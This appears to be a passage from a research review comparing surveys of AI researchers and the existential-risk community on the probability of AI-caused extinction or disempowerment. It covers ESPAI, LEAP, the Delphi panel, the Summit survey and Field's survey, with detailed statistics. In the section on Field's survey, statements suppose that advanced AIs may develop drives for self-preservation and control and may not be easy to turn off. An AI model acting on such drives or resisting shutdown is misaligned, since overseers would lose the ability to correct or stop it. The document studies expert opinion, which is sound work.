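Respondents were not asked for a number, so this result cannot come from the problems with percentages that might inflate the ESPAI answers, such as writing 50% for "I don't know" or 5% for "unlikely". It shows that a large minority takes the danger seriously. But "plausible" has no fixed threshold, and one researcher might use it for a 1% chance while another uses it only for a 20% chance. A nuclear war could also kill a large part of humanity without causing extinction, so some of the 36% may think extinction itself very unlikely.

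The organisers recruited partly through Twitter, conference flyers and free stickers, which made it easy for people with strong opinions to take part. But most of the statements concerned topics such as benchmarks and linguistics, so fear of catastrophe was probably not people's main reason for responding.

### Panels that forecast repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel, known as LEAP, whose members make monthly forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, whom the institute selected instead of sampling from a list of authors. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public.

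In LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts estimated the risk of a catastrophe caused directly by AI that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years, under two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while with rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table compares the experts' medians, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), with the medians for a catastrophe of the same size from the institute's 2022 tournament.

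| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 2022 tournament, AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

Half of the LEAP experts gave 10% or more for the century if progress is rapid, about the same share as answered 10% or more to ESPAI's direct question in 2024. But half of them gave 2% or less if progress is slow. The two questions also cover different events. LEAP's requires mass death but not extinction, and it excludes a permanent loss of human power that kills few people.

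The two scenarios are hard to combine into one estimate. In an earlier wave, the median figure for rapid progress was 23%, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* explains that panellists were predicting how the panel would later describe the progress made, so 23% is not a plain probability. If we treat it as a probability and assume slow progress otherwise, the combined estimate is about 4% by 2100. That would be lower than the tournament specialists' 12%, but medians do not combine exactly, and the calculation leaves out anything between slow and rapid progress.

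The institute's summary gives the experts' medians without quartiles, so it does not show how many experts were far above 10%. Optimists and pessimists both thought that faster progress would raise the risk, because governments and society would have less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Experts disagreed about how separate AI is from other dangers. With rapid progress, the median chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone.

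For smaller disasters, superforecasters were no less worried than experts. LEAP participants also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the superforecasters' median for a catastrophe by 2100 was less than a fifth of the specialists'. Superforecasters' lower estimates for the worst outcomes do not seem to come from general confidence that AI is safe.

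The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another project, which brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. The institute expected that settling one of the most important short-term disputes would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

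The project can't show how common either view is, because the institute selected people from both sides. But it does show how much the estimates depend on the question. When the same people considered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including major falls in population and very low reported well-being, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned group's median was then only a third higher than the sceptics', instead of more than 160 times as high.

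### A lower bar for catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from late 2025, gives probabilities of 10% to 20% for events within five years. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk. For each risk in their own area, they estimated the probability of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, by late 2030.

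The panel's mean probability of a catastrophic result, if organisations and governments carried on as they were, was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Eighteen of the 24 risks reached 10%. If organisations and governments took cheap and practical precautions, five risks still exceeded 10% and all 24 were above 5%.

An outcome counted as "catastrophic" here if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible, such as democracy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm that "could kill millions", although an expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would also count. Saeri and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with those of forecasting tournaments, where a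 catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths and the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

LEAP's question about smaller disasters is a closer match, since it uses the same $100 billion threshold. If such an event happens by 2050, both experts and superforecasters put the chance that it happens by the end of 2031 at 25%. The experts gave a 62% probability of such an event by 2050, which implies about a 16% chance by the end of 2031, in the same range as the Delphi panel's higher figures. The two studies therefore agree fairly well that a very costly AI disaster within about five years is a serious possibility, but neither figure is an estimate of extinction risk.

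The answer format may also have raised the Delphi figures. An expert who spread probability evenly over the five levels would put 20% on "catastrophic", which is close to the panel's highest means. That might help explain why even the lowest-rated of the 24 risks received more than 5%. The published intervals can't show whether this happened, because they describe the panel's mean and not the spread of the experts' answers. For dangerous capabilities, the interval is 16.9% to 26.4%. The experts also read one another's answers between rounds, which may have narrowed their differences.

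### Why only 3% named existential risk

The result that seems to contradict ESPAI most directly comes from a University College London survey of researchers with AI papers on a large preprint archive, conducted in June and July 2024 and first reported in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the team sorted the 3,718 replies into categories. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3.4% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation.

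Karanam, a member of the team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". But the survey asked for only one main worry, so the 3.4% excludes anyone whose second-greatest worry is extinction. A researcher could see a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at some point in the future and still name misinformation as the main worry, because they are almost certain that faked videos will disrupt the next election.

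Portfolio reports that when the 2024 ESPAI listed possible developments over the next thirty years, 83% of respondents called the easier spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern. The shares were 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals and 43% for AI causing a catastrophe. Yet 51% of those who answered the direct question in the same survey gave a probability of 10% or more.

Open questions also favour whatever comes to mind first. Rethink Priorities makes this point about a poll that asked the public for three possible causes of human extinction, in which only about 7% of American respondents and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. A question that names AI and extinction also gets estimates from people who would not have raised the subject themselves. The 3.4% is the share of researchers who brought up existential risk unprompted, while ESPAI's figures measure how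 many assign it a sizeable probability when asked.

The 3.4% might have been larger if the team had sorted the answers differently. Fears about "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) had their own categories, although ESPAI's direct question covers permanent disempowerment. The combined share is at most 8.4%, since one answer could fall into up to three categories. Low shares were normal in this survey, where even the most common worry reached only 10.6%.

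Grace has criticised the London survey's method, putting its response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI in 2023. The 4% counts only people whose answers the London team analysed, while the team's own figure of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 7.6% is the fairer comparison because ESPAI's 15% also includes partial replies, but it is still about half of ESPAI's rate. The London team offered no payment and acknowledges that its respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative. But a low response rate would not explain the gap between 3% and 51%, which exists mainly because the questions were different.

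O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities hides their uncertainty and the variety of their views. A median does hide the variety, but the full ESPAI answers show a great deal of it. The O'Donovan survey is good evidence that extinction is not what most AI researchers worry about from day to day. It also suggests that few of those with high estimates are preoccupied with the subject. If the two samples held similar views, and everyone in the 3.4% would have given ESPAI 25% or more, that group would be only about an eighth of the 26% who gave such estimates in 2024.

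### Which findings depend on the question

Researchers disagree in every study that can test for it. Michie's respondents split between calling the risk "negligible" and describing it in stronger words, more than a third of language researchers found a disaster on the scale of nuclear war plausible, and the 2019 medians are so low that the averages must be higher. But none of these studies reports what share of researchers put the risk above 25% on a question like ESPAI's. ESPAI's finding that about a quarter of researchers give such high estimates of extinction or disempowerment therefore has no independent confirmation, although there is good evidence for a smaller or less clearly defined minority.

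These surveys find high hopes alongside the fears. Large majorities of the language researchers thought their field's effect on the world had been good and would remain so. In the London survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, which classed 40.9% as seeing both high risks and high benefits, twice the share among the public. These studies use agreement scales and ratings, so the mixture of hope and fear cannot result from asking for percentages.

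The size of the estimates varies much more. Questions with five outcomes have given medians of 2% and 5% for "extremely bad" results, while ESPAI's direct question has given 5% and 10%. The LEAP experts' median for a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, and the Delphi panel's figures are high partly because a financial loss could qualify as catastrophic. The groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed gave means from 6% to 24% on the same question, so the choice of respondents can affect the result as much as the choice of question.

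## Who gives the high estimates?

Grace and colleagues compared respondents to the 2023 survey by whether they worked in universities or companies, by the continent where they took their first degree, and by how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The table gives each group's median answer to the direct question and its medians for three of the five outcomes of HLMI. "More thought" means "a lot" or "a great deal", and "less thought" means "a little" or "very little".

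| Group | Direct question | "Extremely good" | "On balance bad" | "Extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 5% | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Industry | 5% | 12.75% | 15% | 5% |
| First degree in Asia | 10% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| First degree in North America | 5% | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| More thought | 9% | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| Less thought | 5% | 10% | 12% | 5% |

All six groups have the same median for "extremely bad" outcomes. On the direct question, the medians differed only by region and prior thought, and they don't show how large the differences in opinion were. The median tends to jump from 5% to 10%, so the share of people giving 10% or more could be 51% among those educated in Asia and 49% among those educated in North America, or 65% and 35%. Grace and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these medians.

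The researchers educated in Asia weren't more pessimistic overall. They gave a higher probability to "extremely good" outcomes than those educated in North America, and a lower probability to "on balance bad" ones. They also expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. Perhaps they expect AI to have larger effects in both directions, but the medians aren't enough to confirm this.

Career stage made little difference. AI Impacts reports that 57.8% of all respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance. The share was 62.3% among people with at least 100 citations, 59% among those with at least 1,000, and 56.3% among those with at least 10,000. Time in the field mattered slightly more, as the share was 54.4% after five years, 51.4% after ten and 48% after twenty. AI Impacts doesn't say how many people were in each group. If 200 respondents had twenty years' experience, their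 share would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the gap of nearly ten points from the overall share is probably real. But the 5% threshold only separates people with some worry from people with almost none, so it doesn't show whether newcomers are more likely to give high estimates such as 25% or 60%.

### A probable misprint about prior thought

The preprint by Grace and colleagues reports a much larger difference by prior thought, but one of the figures behind it can't be right. In one of its tables, 71% of the 1,113 respondents who had thought more about the subject gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought less. The first group's median for those outcomes was 5%, so at most half of them could have gone above 10%. The 71% also conflicts with the figure for the whole sample, in which only 38% gave 10% or more. If 71% were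 correct, fewer than 3% of the remaining 970 or so respondents, who had given the subject a middling amount of thought, could have given 10% or more.

The table has a similar problem with "extremely good" outcomes. It shows only 41% of the people who had thought more giving these outcomes a probability above 10%, although that group's median was 15%. Both conflicts disappear if the 71% and the 41% were swapped. In that case, 41% of those who had thought more and 34% of those who had thought less gave "extremely bad" outcomes a sizeable probability. The seven-point gap has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it is probably real, though modest. The journal version reports only that people who had thought more gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, which fits the swapped figures.

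If the correction is right, people who had thought more made up about 44% of those who gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 10% or more, compared with 41% of the whole sample. A high estimate would therefore be almost no evidence of how much thought a researcher had put into it.

### Field's survey of beliefs

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find the beliefs behind the disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies (about 10%). Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the work. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry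 and 9% were safety researchers.

Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, but despite the title, they didn't give probabilities. Field based the statements on common objections to AI safety, which the language model Claude had extracted from 42 interviews with AI experts. Respondents also rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning.

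Field found two clusters of beliefs. The first, "AI as a controllable tool", includes the beliefs that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who held these beliefs also tended to want AGI sooner, which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Agreement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI averaged 3.4 among respondents who wanted AGI "soon" and 1.8 among those who wanted it never to arrive. The second cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", includes the beliefs that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

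This is useful evidence that people's estimates of extinction risk depend on what they expect advanced AI to be. But Field's analysis groups statements, not people, so it doesn't show that researchers form two camps. If answers were spread evenly over the five-point scale, their standard deviation would be 1.41, and two opposed camps would make it higher. It was 1.32 or less for all nine statements and 1.07 for the statement that AIs will be mere tools, so many respondents must have been near the middle. At least 20% of respondents also agreed with statements from both sets, since 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated.

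Respondents who were more familiar with safety research tended to be more concerned, but the relationship was weak. One of the four safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in existence. Only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between −0.4 and −0.05.

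The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people. Of those who knew this term, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 25 people knew the term, so 15% is about four people.

Safety researchers may account for much of the negative correlation between knowledge of instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field's averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, so the group probably had seven people. They disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 compared with 3.27 for academics. If they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did on the five-point scale, they alone could produce a correlation of around −0.16, and the correlation among other researchers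 could be close to zero.

Field also acknowledges that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply and that only 87 people reached the final third of the questionnaire.

### Does study cause worry, or worry cause study?

Both surveys found that people who know more about the arguments for AI risk are somewhat more worried. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. On this reading, more researchers would be worried if they had studied the arguments, and the high estimates would deserve extra weight because they would come disproportionately from informed people.

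The other reading is that people study the subject because they are already worried. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility and say it makes their result hard to interpret. People who can explain what a rising sign is are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but that doesn't mean sceptics would believe in it if they read more. The terms in Field's questionnaire come from the literature on AI safety, and researchers who find its premises implausible have little reason to read enough of it to learn a term like "coherent extrapolated volition", the most obscure of the four.

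A third factor could also produce the link. Someone who expects very capable machines within ten years has more reason than others to think about their social impacts and to worry about them. Colleagues matter too, since a doctoral student who joins a safety group will probably pick up some of its opinions.

In a small experiment within Field's survey, respondents read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. With about 22 people per passage, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, and few researchers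 would change their minds after reading for five minutes. The result counts against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments, but it is little evidence of what a month of study would do.

The best way to tell whether study raises estimates or worry leads to study would be to follow the same researchers over several years. Suppose AI Impacts asked a thousand researchers for their estimates and how much they had read about the risk, then asked again two years later. If study raises estimates, those who took up the subject in between should have started with about the same estimates as the others and ended with higher ones. If worry leads to study, their estimates should already have been higher at the start. The ESPAI can't show this, because it takes a new sample each round and publishes answers anonymously. LEAP could, since its members answer repeatedly, if the institute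 also asked them what they had read.

Following people over time wouldn't rule out every third factor, because a striking new AI system might make someone both worried and curious in the same month. A longer version of Field's experiment would avoid this problem. Organisers could pay a random half of a group of researchers to take a course on the strongest arguments on both sides, then compare the two halves a year later. The participants would have to include sceptics. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed one audience twice, but its median answer before the event was already between 40% and 60%, so any change would be weak evidence of how researchers who start at 1% would respond.

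### A separate group or one end of a range?

The people who answer 25% or more don't appear to be a separate group. They are a minority, but a cutoff at 25% would create a minority in any spread of answers. If they were a separate group, we would expect a cluster of high answers with few answers between it and the rest, and the published figures show no such gap. In 2024, 25% of respondents gave at least 10% but less than 25%, almost as many as gave 25% or more. The 2023 figures show no gap above 10% either. Their only obvious gap is between 5% and 10%, and it comes from people's preference for round numbers.

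There could still be a small cluster of answers that these figures don't show. A chart of the individual answers would show it, but a cluster at 50% would be ambiguous, because some people write 50% when they mean they don't know.

Support for safety research also extends beyond the respondents with high estimates. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Even if that 70% included everyone who put the risk at 20% or more, about 60% of the remaining respondents must have wanted the same. According to Grace and colleagues, support rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, while the median estimate for "extremely bad" outcomes did not change.

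Opinions on the pace of AI are even less closely tied to the estimates. Grace and colleagues asked 675 of the 2023 respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 4.8% chose "much slower", while 29.9% chose "somewhat slower", 26.9% the current speed, 22.8% "somewhat faster" and 15.6% "much faster". So at most about a fifth of the people who put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 20% or more can have wanted much slower progress. Since 65% preferred the current speed or faster, at least a quarter of those who put the risk at 10% or more must have been among them.

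Expected dates for HLMI might divide researchers more clearly, because people who expect it soon also expect less time to solve its dangers. People educated in Asia expected HLMI sooner and had a higher median on the direct question, which suggests a possible link, but a difference between regions doesn't show that the same individuals hold both views. Grace and colleagues also asked 671 respondents how much their expectations about the arrival of HLMI differed from a typical AI researcher's. Only 10% thought they disagreed a lot, while 46% saw a moderate disagreement and 44% not much of one.

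If the high estimates come from a separate group, it is most plausibly people with a particular interest in the subject, like the safety researchers in Field's sample, whose average answers were far from everyone else's on several statements. But in the 2023 ESPAI, so few respondents reported such an interest that they could make up at most about two fifths of those who put the risk at 20% or more.

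## How large is the gap with the risk community once like is compared with like?

An estimate of 25% or more is at the high end of the range among AI researchers, but 25% is the middle answer in the risk community. The best recent evidence comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small, invitation-only meeting of people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34.1%.

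The attendees' answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 14% to 50% and a standard deviation of 24.2 points. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, and a smaller cluster began at 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more, and all answers fell between 5% and 95%.

These 59 people came from the organisers' guest list. Some members of the community complained that the list favoured one cluster of like-minded organisations and left too little room for other groups, such as campaigners for a pause in AI development. One guessed that the list covered about 30% of thinking about AI safety. The organisers accepted that they had selected people who care about existential risk. If the 59 were a random sample of some larger group, the standard error of the mean would be about 3 points.

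### Two earlier surveys that disagreed

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He received 44 replies. Both questions were about the chance that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", the first because of too little technical safety research and the second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

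These figures are old, and they are hard to compare with ESPAI's because the future can lose most of its potential value without anyone dying or losing power to machines. Respondents also read the questions differently. One who answered 50% to the question about unintended behaviour added that, on a narrower reading, their answer would be about 15%.

At about the same time, another team surveyed much the same community and received 75 replies. It asked for the probability of an "existential catastrophe due to AI", a term that also covered a future in which humanity survives but falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. The median was 10% and the mean was 23%. For a catastrophe within fifty years, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%.

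Two surveys of overlapping groups, with broadly similar definitions, had medians of 10% and 30%. Part of the difference comes from who replied. Of Bensinger's 27 respondents who named an employer, five worked at MIRI, and their mean answer on unintended behaviour was about 80%, while the rest averaged 28%. In the other survey, only one of the 43 who named an employer worked at MIRI. That survey also had respondents choose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Bensinger had respondents enter their own number, but he acknowledged that people who knew his high estimate might have given answers closer to it.

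ESPAI's median for the general wording was 5% in 2022, the nearest year. The risk community's median was six times as high on Bensinger's question about unintended behaviour and twice as high in the other survey. The size of the gap therefore depends on which figure is used for the community as well as which is used for the field.

Bensinger's results also show that the groups overlap at the low end. He had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than 10% on a drastic loss of value from unsolved technical safety problems. On his closest question, only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations who worked on technical safety or strategy gave more than 10%. The other eight gave no more than the median ESPAI respondent in 2024 gave to extinction or disempowerment.

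The people who lead the work don't give the highest estimates either. The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had a median estimate of about 50% before the event, twice that of the Summit's attendees. The audience's question was closer to ESPAI's, but the organisers had added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI development, which probably raised the answers.

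### The same statistic on both sides

The table compares each statistic with its counterpart, because setting the Summit's mean of 34% beside the field's 2023 median of 5% would make the gap look almost sevenfold.

| Statistic | Field, 2023, general wording | Field, 2024, wordings pooled | Summit, 2026 | Summit ÷ field 2023 | Summit ÷ field 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | about 1% | 1% | 14% | 14 | 14 |
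| Median | 5% | 10% | 25% | 5 | 2.5 |
| Upper quartile | about 20% | 25% | 50% | 2.5 | 2 |
| Mean | 16.2% | 18.2% | 34.1% | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The 2023 median and mean come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2023 quartiles are inferred from the difference between that median and mean. The 2024 mean comes from Portfolio. The 2024 quartiles come from Hanania, assuming that his figures describe the pooled answers.

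Between the 2023 and 2024 columns, the ratio of medians halves while the ratio of means hardly changes. The ratio of medians halves because the field's median jumped from one round number to another, not because the field got twice as close to the risk community in fourteen months.

The ratio between the two groups' estimates is largest among the least worried people in each group and falls to about 2 among the most worried. The gap in percentage points grows instead, from 13 at the lower quartile to 25 at the upper one. Measured by ratios, the community differs from the field mainly in its lack of people who consider the risk tiny. The upper quartiles matter more for comparing how much total probability each group puts on disaster, because the gap in points is widest there.

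In 2024, 26% of AI researchers put the risk at 25% or more, which was the risk community's median. At the Summit, between half and about three quarters of attendees did, or two to three times the share among researchers. The ratio is similar at a higher threshold. About 5% of researchers gave 70% or more in 2023, compared with 15% of Summit attendees, though that 15% is nine people, too few for a precise figure.

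Estimates also vary more within each group than between the groups. The two means are 16 points apart, but the standard deviation within each group is about 24 points. Attendance at the Summit is therefore a weaker predictor of someone's estimate than the difference in means suggests.

### The field's middle against its own worried half

Some people argue that there is hardly any gap between the field and the risk community. They say the community gives the same answers as the field's own concerned members, and that the gap is between those members and the middle of the field. Portfolio's shares for 2024 can be used to test this. The mean of all the answers was 18.2%, and 51% of respondents gave 10% or more.

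- The 49% who gave less than 10% supplied between 0 and 4.9 points of the mean (49% of 10).
- The 51% who gave 10% or more supplied the rest, between 13.3 and 18.2 points.
- Dividing by 0.51 puts the average answer of this group between 26% and 36%.

The Summit's mean of 34.1% falls inside this range. Hanania's quartiles narrow the range to between 30% and 35%, because a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and so added almost nothing to the overall mean. The more worried half of the field therefore gives about the same average estimate as the Summit's attendees.

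After allowing for people invited by mistake, AI Impacts wrote to roughly 15,000 eligible researchers in 2024. If those who replied were typical, about 4,000 of the 15,000 would give an estimate at or above the Summit's median. Even if researchers with estimates of 10% or more were one and a half times as likely to reply as others, the number would be close to 3,000. High estimates are therefore common among ordinary conference authors, not only in the risk community.

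But this comparison is lopsided, because it sets only the researchers who gave high answers against everyone at the Summit, including those who gave low ones. A fair comparison would use the Summit's upper half. The lower half gave answers between 5% and 25%, and half of that group gave 14% or less. Their average was therefore between 9.5% and 19.5%, which puts the upper half's average between 49% and 59%. That is at least 13 points above the 30% to 35% for the field's upper half, a difference about as large as the gap between the two overall means.

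A better test would choose the field's concerned members by something other than their answers. The closest published measure is how much respondents had already thought about the subject. In 2023, those who reported more prior thought had a median of 9% on the direct question, nearly twice the median for the whole field but little more than a third of the Summit's 25%. If the risk community were simply the part of the field that had looked into the subject, the 9% and 25% figures should be closer. However, a busy researcher who reports "a lot" of thought may still have thought about the subject much less than someone who works on it full time.

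The lack of low answers at the Summit explains part of the remaining gap. In 2024 a quarter of the field gave 1% or less, while nobody at the Summit gave less than 5%. Leaving out every researcher below 5% would raise the field's mean from 18.2% to between 24% and 35%, depending on how many answered exactly 5%. Because 5% is a popular answer, the new mean is probably in the mid-twenties, which would close a bit less than half of the gap.

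The lack of near-zero answers at the Summit is a real difference between the groups, but it is weak evidence that studying the risk makes people worried. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand is unlikely to spend a career trying to prevent it.

The argument is about half right. The field does contain a large group whose estimates match the risk community's, and comparing the community with the field's median hides that group. But the two populations still differ, because a larger share of the community is above every high threshold and almost no one in it gives the lowest estimates.

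### What the mismatches do to the ratio

The Summit's organisers and AI Impacts asked different questions at different times. Some of these differences widen the apparent gap, and others narrow it.

ESPAI respondents estimate the chance that AI causes the catastrophe. The Summit's question didn't specify a cause, so answers could include engineered pandemics or nuclear war. One attendee wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Most attendees probably had AI foremost in mind, but how much of the 34.1% is about AI is unknown. The LEAP experts' medians for a catastrophe by 2100 with rapid progress, 15% from any cause and 10% from AI alone, give a rough idea of how large AI's share might be. If two thirds of the Summit's probability were also about AI, its mean would be 22.7%, only a quarter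 higher than the field's.

The two groups were surveyed fourteen months apart, the field in December 2024 and the Summit's attendees in February 2026. ESPAI's pooled mean rose by about 1.6 percentage points in the fourteen months before the 2024 survey. If it had risen by the same amount over the next fourteen months, the field's mean would have been 19.8% by the time of the Summit.

A newer poll gives mixed evidence of such a rise. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century. That is no higher than ESPAI's 51% in 2024. But nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, whereas only 34% of ESPAI's respondents in 2024 preferred slower progress,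 according to Portfolio. With 103 respondents and questions that differ from ESPAI's, the poll cannot show whether researchers' views have changed.

The Summit's question stops at 2100, about 74 years away. Of ESPAI's three wordings, only the hundred-year one has a similar limit. Its mean in 2023 was 14.4%, compared with 16.6% for all three together. Applying the same ratio to the 2024 mean of 18.2% would give about 15.8%.

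The 2100 limit probably made less difference to the answers of the Summit's attendees. Their median year for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Someone who expects the dangerous period to begin within ten years would place nearly all of the risk before 2100.

**Severity.** ESPAI's question covers disempowerment that is "similarly permanent and severe" to extinction, while the Summit's question says only "permanent". Summit attendees interpreted this differently in their comments. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. The looser wording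 probably raised some answers and so widened the gap, but nobody can estimate by how much from the published results.

The setting could have pushed Summit attendees' estimates up or down. ESPAI was a general survey about AI, while the attendees answered around a conference on existential risk. The organisers had circulated memos about the dangers, though they think many attendees replied before reading any of them. Attendees also knew that the organisers might publish their answers, and some people in the community admit to lowering the estimates they give in public so as not to seem strange.

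If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were one and a half times as likely as others to answer ESPAI, the field's true mean for 2024 would be about 15%, and the measured gap with the risk community would be too small. The Summit's selection bias works differently, because the risk community consists of people who chose to join it.

The next table shows how each adjustment would change the ratio of the means. The sizes are illustrations based on the figures above, not measurements.

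| Adjustment | Summit mean | Field mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 18.2% | 1.9 |
| A third of the Summit's probability is about causes other than AI | 22.7% | 18.2% | 1.2 |
| The field's mean rose by another 1.6 points before February 2026 | 34.1% | 19.8% | 1.7 |
| The field answers with a hundred-year limit | 34.1% | 15.8% | 2.2 |
| Worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to reply | 34.1% | 15.2% | 2.2 |
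| All four | 22.7% | 14.4% | 1.6 |

The corrections for date and time limit nearly cancel each other. The most important difference is that the Summit's question didn't name a cause. This is also the easiest to fix, by adding the words "caused by AI". If half of the attendees' probability were about other causes, their mean for AI would be 17%, slightly below the field's. Half seems too large a share for a group whose main concern is AI, but the published answers don't rule it out.

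### When both sides answer the same question

The Forecasting Research Institute has avoided most of these mismatches by asking worried and less worried people the same questions at the same time. In its 2022 tournament, the specialists' median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3%, still about eight times the superforecasters' median. Differences in wording or date can't explain that gap.

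Individual answers were even further apart. Among specialists and superforecasters together, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile for extinction caused by AI was about one in a million and the 95th percentile was 37%. The 95th percentile was therefore nearly 400,000 times the 5th, even though the forecasters had spent months on the question.

Neither tournament group represents the people compared above well. Superforecasters are not AI researchers, and the specialists included experts on other dangers. The specialists' 3% is also lower than AI researchers' 5% median on the hundred-year question, partly because the tournament asked only about extinction, not disempowerment. The tournament shows that groups can disagree widely even when they answer the same question, but it does not measure the gap between conference authors and the risk community.

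The tournament's four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. If the gap came mainly from one side not having heard the other's arguments, the discussion should have had more effect. Views may have changed so little because nothing happened during the tournament that both sides would have accepted as a test.

The institute looked for such tests in its later project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The participants tried to identify events before 2030 that would change their minds, but finding out whether one of the best of these events had happened would have narrowed a gap of almost 20 percentage points by only about one point.

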